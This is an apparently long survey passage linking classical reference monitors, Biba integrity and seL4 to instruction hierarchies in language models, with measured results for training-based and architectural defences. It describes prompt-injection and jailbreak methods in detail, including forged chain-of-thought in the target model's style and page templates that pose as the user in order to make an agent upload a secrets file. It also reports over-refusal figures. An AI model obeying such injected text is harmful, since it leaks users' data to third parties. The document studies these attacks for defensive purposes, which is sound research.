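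Capabilities and access lists are ways of recording who may do what. Either is worthless if a program can get around the mechanism that enforces it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reports the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on letting people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel assumed that one of the users was malicious and could run any program he liked. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to data, devices or other programs against a table of authorized accesses. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

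1. It must be tamper-proof. This rules out any design in which a program can alter the check or the table, as ordinary programs could alter important data structures in Windows 95.
2. The system must always invoke it. This rules out exemptions for trusted programs, unless the designers count those programs as part of the mechanism and hold them to the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test it completely. This rules out a mechanism that seems to work but is too large or complicated for anyone to establish that it works in every case.

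The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But the system did not always invoke this check, because the hardware suspended it while most of the operating system ran, including when the operating system was acting on a user's behalf. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze. Anderson cites the number of successful break-ins as evidence that the mechanism could be tampered with.

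The third requirement reflects the panel's low opinion of testing by attack. Expert teams had tried to break into various systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel argued that even a failed attempt would be no basis for calling a system secure, because the result depends on the team's skill and another flaw may remain. Developers who measure how often attacks succeed against a language model face the same difficulty.

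Anderson notes that a reference monitor relies on the system to identify users correctly, on physical security and on working hardware. The people who build it also have to be trustworthy, since any of them could plant a trap door.

### Principles for the details

In 1975 the designers of the Multics ring hardware published eight principles for protection mechanisms. They presented the principles as warnings, meaning that a designer who departs from one should look for trouble there. Four of the principles are directly relevant to language models.

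Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and if it stores the result of a check to save time, it has to update that result when permissions change. The CAP computer, for example, kept copies of up to 64 capabilities in a fast, ready-to-use form. When a program overwrote an original, the processor disabled the stale copy and anything that depended on it.

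Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. E. L. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel, suggested this in 1965. The default makes mistakes easier to notice, because a legitimate user soon complains if a designer forgets to grant a permission, whereas if the designer forgets to forbid something, everything appears to work until an attacker finds the gap.

Least privilege means that each program runs with only the rights its job requires, which limits the damage from an error and the number of programs to examine afterwards. An agent that runs every tool call with the user's full authority violates this principle even without an attacker. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. This inspection is necessary because ordinary users do not try unwanted ways in, so ordinary use does not reveal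 them.

### Biba's integrity rules

The mechanisms described so far control which objects a program can reach, but not how reading one object might affect what it does to another. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation addressed this in the 1970s with rules that give every program and object an integrity level, based on how far others can rely on it. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own level, or write to objects or call programs above it. These rules prevent less reliable data from reaching more reliable programs and objects.

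The strict version would forbid an agent working at the user's level to read a web page at all. Biba also described a more permissive version, known as the low-water-mark policy. A program may read anything, but its level then changes:

new level = min(program's level, level of the data it read)

The limits on writing and calling still apply, but now use the lower level. Suppose the user's files have level 2 and the web page has level 0. The agent starts at level 2 and can edit the files. Reading the page lowers its level to min(2, 0) = 0, and the system then refuses any further edits, however reasonable they look. The effective ring applies the same idea to one address at a time, whereas Biba's level applies to the whole program and can only fall.

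Biba's rules protect data from corruption but not from disclosure. An agent at level 0 could still read the private file, because the file is at a higher level, and write its contents to an outside address at level 0. To prevent that, the designers would have to treat the tool that sends files as a program at level 2, which the agent could no longer call after reading the page.

### A kernel with a proof

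For decades, few systems came close to Anderson's third requirement. The best-known system that does is seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. It keeps capabilities in the kernel's own memory, and programs refer to them by position, much as Dennis and Van Horn proposed.

To verify a kernel, people write down in formal logic what each system call should do, then prove that the code never does anything else. In 2009, a group at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed such a proof for seL4's C code using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. The proof covers all inputs, including those nobody has thought to try. It implies, among other things, that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer and that every system call finishes. Testing had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. The whole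 effort took about 20 person-years.

A kernel that matches its specification can still be insecure if the specification allows something harmful. So the group then proved that the specification enforces integrity, meaning that a program can change only what its capabilities permit. Later proofs covered the flow of information between programs and whether the compiled machine code matches the C code.

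All of these results depend on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware were correct. The proof about machine code removed the need to trust the compiler on the processors it covers, but it still assumes correct hardware, so the proofs do not rule out a flaw like Meltdown. The integrity proof also assumes that whoever sets up the system assigns the initial capabilities according to the intended policy. If they give the game a capability for the passwords, the kernel will correctly let the game read them.

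### The guarantees

No system described here offers all of the following guarantees, and each guarantee depends on working hardware and correctly set permissions. Where a system offers one, it holds against programs written to defeat it.

1. The system checks every access, whether or not the program cooperates.
2. A program cannot alter the check or the rules behind it.
3. The outcome depends on the rights that come with a request, and no choice of wording or disguise can change it.
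4. A program cannot create rights for itself, and can pass on only rights that it already has.
5. The processor does not execute data as instructions unless privileged software has marked that memory as executable.
6. A privileged program can act on a request with the requester's rights, so that the requester cannot borrow the program's own.
7. After a program has read unreliable data, it cannot change anything that others rely on more.
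8. If no rule grants an access, the system refuses it.
9. People can examine the whole mechanism and prove, under stated assumptions, that it works for every possible input.

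## How a language model ranks instructions by source

A language model has no ring register, so any priority the system role has over the tool role must come from the model's weights. Developers adjust the weights by training the model on conversations in which instructions conflict and the response follows the instruction from the higher role.

### Training on conflicting instructions

The model converts every token in the context window, including the role markers, into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates those numbers using the tokens that came before. A marker can therefore influence how the model processes the text after it. At first, though, no marker outranks another, so developers could swap the system and tool markers before training and end up with an equivalent model.

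Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by training it further on example conversations, largely generated with other language models. For instructions that agree, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces in different roles, and trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to respond as if the lower-ranked instruction were absent, or to refuse if that was impossible.

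In one of their examples, the system message is a request for the main verbs in some sentences, and the user's text is a command to produce a greeting instead. The correct response lists the verbs in the command. To obtain responses like this, the group used a temporary system message to tell the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard the cases where the model obeyed those instructions anyway. Then they trained the model on the remaining responses without the temporary message, so that it would behave as if the message were always there.

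For web pages, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train another model to write instructions into search results, rewarding it when its text misled the target model. They then trained the target model to respond as if the inserted text were missing. In this version of the hierarchy, they assumed that every instruction in tool output conflicts with what the user wants. That assumption holds for the page with the hidden sentence about the private file, but not when a user asks the agent to install a program by following a page's directions.

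Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, improved by more than 30%, although the group had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

The improvement on jailbreaks suggests that the model learned something broader than a list of known attacks, but the training method leaves open what that was. When developers train on example responses, they adjust the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

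loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | ρ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here ρ is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired response. The loss falls whenever the model gives those tokens a higher probability, whichever features of ρ it uses. If the unwanted commands in the training data always come last, or always have a certain tone, the model can reduce the loss by relying on position or tone and ignoring the marker. According to Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that such shortcuts occur. When developers always pair the same role with the same task, a model can learn to rely on position instead of the role.

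### The written rankings

OpenAI ranks instructions in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the version current at the end of 2025, OpenAI's most basic rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and default guidelines that developers and users can override. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority of their own, but a higher-ranked message can give them some. For example, a user who asks an agent to follow a page's installation directions gives the page authority for that task. This avoids the problem with the earlier assumption about tool output, but the model then has to judge how far the page's authority extends. If the directions include uploading a file, the user may or may not have agreed to that.

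Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should take instructions only from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though the ranking is not meant to be strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that they are there and then do what the user wants.

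On Multics, the supervisor turned the written access rules into numbers for the processor to compare. There is no comparable step for putting a sentence of the Model Spec into a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained Astra, its largest GPT-6 model, on varied examples of the Model Spec's principles in real situations and examples of how to identify and resist prompt injection. OpenAI's stated aim was "to develop judgment that generalizes to new situations". Whether that judgment does generalize has to be tested for each model.

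### A field for data only

StruQ (2024) and SecAlign (2025), methods from Sizhe Chen, David Wagner and colleagues, use a simpler ranking. The application puts its instruction in one field and all outside text in a separate data field, and the model should never follow an instruction in the data field. The design imitates the parameterized queries that protect databases.

Ordinary software handles part of the separation. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark the two fields, and a filter deletes any imitation of them from the outside text, so a web page's author cannot close the data field early and start a new instruction. The rest comes from training, in which Chen and colleagues inserted extra instructions into the data field of some examples and trained the model to respond only to the instruction in the proper field.

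SecAlign also shows the model what it should avoid. Each example comes with two responses, y⁺, which follows the application's instruction, and y⁻, which follows the inserted one. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives a response, and π₀(y) for the probability before this training began. Then

d = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

loss = log(1 + e^(−βd))

The quantity d measures how much more training has raised the probability of the good response than that of the bad one, and the constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to d. Because the loss falls as d grows, training widens the gap between the two probabilities, whereas StruQ only raises the probability of the good response.

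StruQ and SecAlign make a model somewhat less useful, since an application cannot ask it to follow directions that appear in the data. They also separate instructions from data less strictly than parameterized queries do, because the model still computes each token from both fields together. The filter guarantees that the field markers are genuine, but the model relies on training to treat the fields differently.

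### What the laboratories report

OpenAI has measured how well a model keeps to the ranking for each pair of roles. Its IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks for reinforcement learning in which instructions from different roles conflict. OpenAI reports these scores, out of 1, for GPT-5 Mini before and after training on it:

| Roles in conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
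| Developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training helped with every conflict that involved the user but not with conflicts between system and developer. The model apparently did not learn one comparison that covers all pairs, although the cause may be that the training data contained fewer conflicts of one kind. Multics used the same circuit to compare every pair of rings, so it could have eight rings without any comparison being less reliable than the others. A model's success on some pairs may not carry over to others, which matters for agents that take input from many tools and from other agents. A ranking with n levels has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 for three roles and 66 for twelve.

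After the training, GPT-5 Mini kept its scores on science and mathematics tests, but its win rate in chat comparisons with the older model o1 fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66. Its score on IH-Challenge's test for unnecessary refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00.

OpenAI trains its larger models against GPT-Red, a model it built to find successful attacks. In OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to measure the results of the training. The Astra card divides these attacks into two groups. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer. In an indirect attack, text from a third party is meant to divert an agent from what the user asked. The reported score is the share of attacks that the model resists, averaged over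 queries.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports that Sol, the version of GPT-6 that paying ChatGPT users get, scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update of October 7. Cross describes the direct test as including commands in retrieved data, but OpenAI defines it as covering only attempts by the user, so the 99.99% is not evidence of how well Sol resists commands in web pages or email.

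The table compares these figures with those for other OpenAI models. The GPT-5.6 figures here are 100% minus the August attack success rates that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports.

| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | about 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | | 97.06% |
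| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | 99.99% | 97.13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October 2026) | 99.79% | 95.80% |

OpenAI has since moved on to another generation, which it describes in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17.

Direct attacks now almost never succeed on this test. Attacks in the user's messages are also easier to resist than attacks in third-party text, because an agent has to read that text closely to do its job. Astra resists indirect attacks much better than Sol, a model in the same family. Luna, the smallest, did slightly worse in October than its predecessor had in August, but OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, so the difference may not be real.

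A model's learned ranking of instructions can weaken when the developer trains a new version. VentureBeat reports that the score on an older OpenAI test of known attacks fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since retired its older tests because recent models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them.

Scores also depend heavily on who writes the attacks. GPT-Red contributed to both Astra's training and its test, so Astra may be best prepared for the kind of attacks GPT-Red produces. OpenAI therefore also had Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacks on AI systems, test Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own collection. With safeguards enabled, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the difference from 99.79% comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one.

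Anthropic ran a different test in May 2026, using an attacker that rewrites its attacks to target Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. Sonnet 4.6 had earlier let through 50.7% without safeguards. Anthropic has since released newer models, but comparing results with and without safeguards is still useful because it separates the model's own resistance from the protection around it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages can't be compared with each other, and neither company's figures give the probability that an agent in use will leak someone's data.

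A model can also mistake legitimate input for an attack. According to 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI observed that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test environment for a prompt injection. A warning that an agent should heed often arrives as tool output, the same channel an attacker would use.

### Recognizing the source

Compliance scores do not show how a model tells the roles apart. Suppose the agent on the user's laptop ignores the sentence about the private file. It may do so because the sentence came in the tool role, in which case rewording it would not help the page's author. Or it may do so because its training included many requests for private files, in which case an unfamiliar wording might succeed. Ye and colleagues call the first explanation role perception and the second attack memorization. Only role perception would give a model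 something like the property Karger and Schell valued in the Multics hardware, which worked by form, not content.

One way to test whether a model ranks instructions by source is to move an instruction from one role to another and see whether the response changes. When Geng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025, the output often stayed the same. As Ye and colleagues point out, this could happen because the model doesn't register the role, or because it registers the role but gives it little weight. Developers would need to fix different things in each case.

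Ye and colleagues therefore designed an attack that should work only if the model fails to recognize where text came from. It exploits the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they respond. Providers give this reasoning its own role. A model must act on its reasoning for the reasoning to be useful, so text in that role has great influence in practice. The written rankings cover other people's instructions and give this role no special authority. In the attack, another language model writes fake reasoning in the target's style, concluding that a forbidden request is acceptable. The attacker appends it to a user message or hides it in a web page. If the target recognizes the fake reasoning as outside text, it should judge the argument on its merits.

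The group tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The models were o4-mini, three sizes of GPT-5, and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Without the fake reasoning, the models complied with 0 to 4% of requests. Compliance under ordinary jailbreaks, as reported in OpenAI's model cards, fell within the same range. With the fake reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80% of requests, and the GPT-5 models with 17 to 52%. The attacker needed a single message, with no access to the weights and no repeated attempts.

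Agents were vulnerable too. When a web page contained a fake user command to upload a file of secrets, most models followed it 0 to 2% of the time, though gpt-oss-20b did so 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning to the page raised that rate to between 56 and 70% for all the models.

To check whether the arguments had worked because they were persuasive, the group replaced the justifications with ones that no careful reader would accept, such as a rule that depended on the color of the user's shirt. The success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. They then kept each argument but had a language model rephrase it without the words and sentence patterns typical of the target model's own reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded far more to the style of the reasoning than to its content. Rephrasing can change more than style,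 so the drop alone would be weaker evidence. But a loss of persuasiveness is unlikely to explain it, because absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones.

### Reading the role inside the model

Behavior alone can't show whether the model confused the source or recognized it and complied anyway. For models with public weights, researchers can also examine the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds for each token at a given layer. Ye and colleagues trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its hidden state h. A linear probe of this kind has the form

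P(role r | h) = e^(w_r·h + b_r) / Σₛ e^(w_s·h + b_s)

where s runs over the five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), and training sets the weights w and the constant b for each role. The group calls the probability for the reasoning role a token's "CoTness", short for chain of thought, and that for the user role its "Userness".

The probes were trained on ordinary text from the web. Each passage was placed in all five roles in turn, without changing a word, so a probe could learn only how the role marker affected the hidden state. Training on real conversations would have made the result hard to interpret, because text in the user role usually sounds like a user, and a probe could have learned to detect questions and greetings instead of the role.

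They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the final responses. This confirmed that the probes worked on a conversation, although they had not been trained on any. They then deleted all the markers. A probe that had learned only about markers should have found nothing, but the reasoning still had a CoTness of 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in a single user role, and the reasoning had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of 2%.

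The 85% figure inside user markers comes from this one conversation on one model. A broader test used 200 real conversations and four models from three developers. The researchers put text that users had written into the tool role, which is where a command on a web page appears when an agent reads it.

| Model | Userness in the user role | Userness in the tool role | Probability of tool in the tool role |
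|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If the marker determined Userness, the middle column would be near 0% and the last near 100%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. This claim is somewhat stronger than their results support. The markers shifted Userness by 3 to 12 points, and the probes could not have learned to recognize roles from neutral web text unless the markers left a trace in the hidden states. The results do show that this trace is weak compared with that of style, which an attacker controls.

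They call this mixing of markers with other cues "role confusion." It is as if a processor set its ring register partly from the privilege level the kernel assigned and partly from how much a program's code looked like kernel code.

### Measured confusion and successful attacks

If role confusion causes prompt injection, attacks should succeed more often when the probes measure more of it. The researchers first tested this with the fake reasoning, which had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the models' genuine reasoning. Rephrasing the fake reasoning lowered its CoTness to 29%. Across all 626 attempts, with and without the original style, the success rate rose from 9% among those with the lowest CoTness to 90% among those with the highest. Some of that rise was inevitable because the pooled attempts came from one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed.

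Ordinary injections were harder to test because users have no uniform style that a researcher could remove. The group instead varied how the web page introduced its command, writing 212 templates around the same request to upload a file. Some templates labeled the following text as the user's, some imitated another model's conversation markers, and others named a different role or changed the separators. The group ran 1,000 attempts against an agent asked to summarize a page, and measured the Userness of the command's tokens, excluding the template and the rest of the page.

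The agent uploaded the file in 2% of the attempts with the lowest Userness and in 70% of those with the highest. Claiming to be the user helped. Templates that did so made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Even among these templates, higher Userness went with higher success, so the claim alone doesn't explain the results. Since the command never changed, these differences are hard to attribute to memorized attacks on particular kinds of file. The command comes with a record of its source, the tool marker, which the file name given to Hardy's compiler lacked, but a sentence in the page can largely override that marker.

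The group also applied the probes to the system role, and the results offered an explanation for a 2024 finding by Qin and colleagues that models follow a system message less reliably as it gets longer. The probability that the probes assigned to the system role fell steadily with a token's distance from the start of the context window, and inserting more system markers had no effect. The models seem to have learned to identify system text by its position near the beginning, a shortcut that the training loss permits.

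### What the probes leave open

A linear probe can show that a weighted sum can extract certain information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. The link with attack success is good evidence that the model does use it, or something closely related. But the group changed the text and observed both the probe's reading and the outcome, so some other effect of the wording could have produced both. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the hidden states along the probe's direction, and check whether the agent's behavior changed.

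A probe also cannot rule out that the model keeps a cleaner record of the marker elsewhere. The probe reads certain directions in the hidden state, where style and markers overlap. Other directions may hold a separate trace of the marker, which later training could teach the model to rely on. The probe's five probabilities always add up to 100%, so text that resembles none of the five roles still receives a score for each. A CoTness of 85% means that the token's hidden state resembles reasoning more than it resembles any of the other four roles, and does not measure how sure the model is.

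The group probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot probe commercial models such as GPT-5 because the hidden states are not public, so the evidence about those models comes from their behavior.

OpenAI found the same kind of fake-reasoning attack with an early version of GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News (2026), it succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues had predicted that developers would train models to resist this attack, and that others would replace it as long as style and role remained entangled. The drop in success fits that prediction, but it also fits the more hopeful possibility that training against many automated attacks makes a model rely more on the marker. To investigate this, OpenAI could train role probes on its recent models and repeat the test with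 user-style text in the tool role.

Probes might also help catch attacks. The software that writes the markers could record the true role of every token outside the model, where a web page could not alter it. It could then compare that record with the probe's reading and stop the model before it produces a tool call if the two disagree. Ye and colleagues suggest this as future work. However, the probe's reading would still be an estimate, and web pages contain a lot of harmless text that sounds like a user, so the operator would have to choose a threshold that lets some attacks through or blocks some harmless pages.

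## Privilege labels built into the network

The harness assembles the context window, so it can identify the source of every token. The models described so far receive this information only as markers at the edges of each stretch of text, and have to infer from context which tokens a marker covers. Several research groups have changed the network itself so that every token carries a privilege label. Nothing written on a web page can change the labels on its tokens.

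### Three ways to attach a label

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for it before the first layer. The word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a web page. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list of numbers that depends on the token's source:

input = E[x] + S[h]

Here E[x] is the ordinary embedding of token x, and h is that token's level: 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The table S has one row per level, and training sets its values along with the model's other weights.

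Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use two levels and a fixed operation. Instructions keep their usual embeddings, while the network rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotated embedding is perpendicular to the original, and the only new thing the model has to learn is how to use the rotation. When the group tried other angles on one model, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

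Both methods supply the label once, at the input. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that this limits its effect on later layers. Their method, AIR for short, adds the label again at every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

where xᵢⱼ is the hidden state of token i as it enters layer j, kᵢ is the token's level, and Sⱼ is a table that belongs to that layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters and three levels, the tables add about 400,000 numbers. Zverev and colleagues found some support for the suspicion when they trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With segment embeddings, the probes were perfect at the first layer but did little better in later layers than on an ordinary model. With the rotation, they stayed more accurate throughout.

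### An unforgeable label and a learned response

On Multics, a failed comparison of ring numbers stops a write. In these networks the label enters no such comparison. It changes some of the numbers at the input or between layers, and those numbers then go through the same calculations as everything else. In the earlier notation, the model now computes

p = f(ρ, h, σ)

where h is the list of labels. The harness determines h, and no text in ρ can alter it. But the weights determine what h does to the probabilities p, and the weights come from training. Before training, the rows of S are as interchangeable as role markers. Even after training, no label removes from p the tokens of a tool call that sends the private file. The label is enforced, but obedience to it is learned.

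Researchers can measure the label's effect by changing it without changing the text. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with an unrelated instruction hidden in the data and gave that instruction's tokens the unrotated embeddings. The model then followed the instruction almost twice as often. This is close to the direct test that was missing for the role probes, and it shows that the label affects behavior. It also means the model followed some of the hidden instructions even when they carried the data label, whereas a processor never runs what is in non-executable memory.

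Wu and colleagues made a similar change, giving outside data the user's label. Their three models then resisted 76%, 72% and 77% of attacks, down from 82%, 78% and 87%. Most attacks still failed even though their text now had the label of someone the model should obey, so much of the resistance must have come from the delimiters, the wording or the position of the text. The user's label may also have been ambiguous, because some training examples did not separate the user's instructions from data.

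### The case for labels, tested against delimiters

The designers agree that the model has to be trained to obey, but they argue that training will work more reliably with a better signal. Wu and colleagues point out that delimiters are only a few tokens at the edges of a text, so their influence is likely to weaken in a very long text, and that an attacker who learns the delimiters can imitate them. Labels mark every token, and the harness assigns them by source without having to judge the content. The imitation argument is weaker, since StruQ's filter already keeps false delimiters out. If labels are better than well-filtered delimiters, it is probably because they mark every token.

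The fairest comparison is between models that differ only in the signal. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions, with no attacks among the examples. With delimiters alone, four kinds of injection succeeded 49% of the time on average. Adding segment embeddings lowered this to 34%. The models were about equally useful, with win rates of 72.7% and 72.1% against an older model's responses. But the embeddings helped only when combined with delimiters. Over a wider set of 17 attacks, the model resisted about 25% with either signal alone, no better than with neither, and 51% with both.

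Embeddings made less difference after training on attacks. Delimiters alone then stopped 99.2% of attacks placed at the end of the data, the position used in training, and embeddings raised this to 99.8%. The embeddings helped more when the attacker put text at both the beginning and the end, raising the share of attacks stopped from 83% to 90%.

Zverev and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of segment embeddings. On the same base model and the same four kinds of attack, they measured success rates of 45% with delimiters and 44% with segment embeddings, against 31% with the rotation. Their training data and settings were somewhat different, so the benefit of segment embeddings seems to depend on such details. The rotation did better across the six models they tested, again with no attacks in the training data:

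| Test | Delimiters | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Injections in text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Injections in code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Injections at the end of the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Injections at both ends | 45% | 36% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. The rotation cut the success rate of injections at the end of the data from 47% to 8% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% on Llama 2 7B. Usefulness changed little, except that on one of the two measures Mistral 7B carried out 25% of legitimate instructions instead of 45%.

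Kariyappa and Suh provide the strongest evidence for the designers' argument because they compared three kinds of signal in models trained identically, with attacks included in the training. With each signal, four handwritten attacks succeeded 1% of the time or less, too rarely to show which signal was best. The researchers then assumed an attacker who uses the model's weights to optimize 100 tokens of text so that the model prints "hacked!". The table gives this attack's success rates against models trained with preference pairs, as in SecAlign.

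| Model | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Label at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Adding the label at every layer worked best on all three models and in most cases reduced usefulness only slightly. Segment embeddings did worse than delimiters on the smallest model, so labeling every token is not enough by itself. The attacks were limited to 200 optimization steps, and more steps generally made them stronger. Kariyappa and Suh say their method has no formal guarantee.

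A label also cannot help when a source is entitled to make requests but makes one the model should refuse. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so a label marking the prompt as the user's is correct. Wu and colleagues tried jailbreaks that other researchers had tailored to get past safety training, and their models resisted at most 4% of them, with or without segment embeddings.

### Five levels and unequal margins

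Deployed systems need more than the two or three levels in these experiments. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses five: the platform's rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for an individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data or tool output (4). Bolliger and Jäger trained Llama 3.1 8B on conflicts between all ten pairs of levels, using delimiters and segment embeddings.

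Their loss starts from SecAlign's, in which d measures how far training has favored the good response over the bad one. They add a margin δ:

loss = log(1 + e^(δ − βd))

A larger δ means that training has to separate the two responses further before the loss becomes small. Ordinary preference training has δ = 0 for every conflict. If i is the level that should win and j the level that should lose, the linear version of the new method uses δ = α(j − i), so the margin grows with the distance between them. The bilateral version uses

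δ = α(j − i)(4 − i)

which also grows with the rank of the level under attack. With α = 0.3, the value they chose, a tool output that conflicts with the platform's rules has a margin of 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. One that conflicts with the user's message has a margin of only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the smallest of all. Yet that is the conflict in the example of the web page and the private file, unless the platform's rules also forbid sending the file.

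| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Linear margin | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Bilateral margin | 83.8% | 5.7% |
| Linear margin, no segment embeddings | 67.7% | 57.6% |

Training with the bilateral margin resolved the most conflicts, and the resulting model refused about half as many harmless prompts as one trained without a margin. It resolved 97.5% of conflicts between levels 0 and 4, but only 72% of those between neighboring levels.

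Removing the segment embeddings from the linear version (last row) lowered correct resolutions by only 4 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 57.6%. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that the embeddings mainly set how readily the model refuses. Without them, the model can detect from the delimiters that a prompt has several parts but apparently cannot match each part to its level, so it tends to refuse any prompt with that structure.

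The average changed little, but results changed a lot for conflicts between the user and tool output, where the model without embeddings did worse than the original model had before any of this training. It rarely obeyed the lower-ranked instruction, but it often didn't carry out the higher-ranked one, and a correct resolution requires ignoring the former and following the latter. An agent like this might keep the private file safe but fail to summarize the page.

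These results come from one model and one training run per version, and Bolliger and Jäger did not test attacks designed against their method. Their software determines each token's level by parsing the delimiters, so forging a label is no harder than forging the delimiters.

### Restricting attention

A label can also control how much of a text reaches the rest of the computation. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, and each layer has many of them. Each head gives every earlier token a score s for its relevance to the current token, then collects information from the earlier tokens in proportion to eˢ.

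Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, borrow the vocabulary of protection rings. The application assigns ring 0 to the system prompt, ring 1 to the model's own output, ring 2 to the user and other trusted text, and ring 3 to untrusted text. Besides adding a label to each embedding, the network adjusts the attention scores:

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

where rᵢ is the ring of the token that is collecting information and rⱼ the ring of the token that supplies it. The table B has 16 entries, shared by every head. At the start of the second stage of training, the entries for rings 1 and 2 reading from ring 3 are strongly negative and the rest are zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that delimiters and labels fail when they leave it to the model to honor them, and they describe their table as a "physical-level separation". That overstates what it does. An entry of −δ multiplies a token's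 share by e^(−δ), which is small but not zero, and training can then change the entry.

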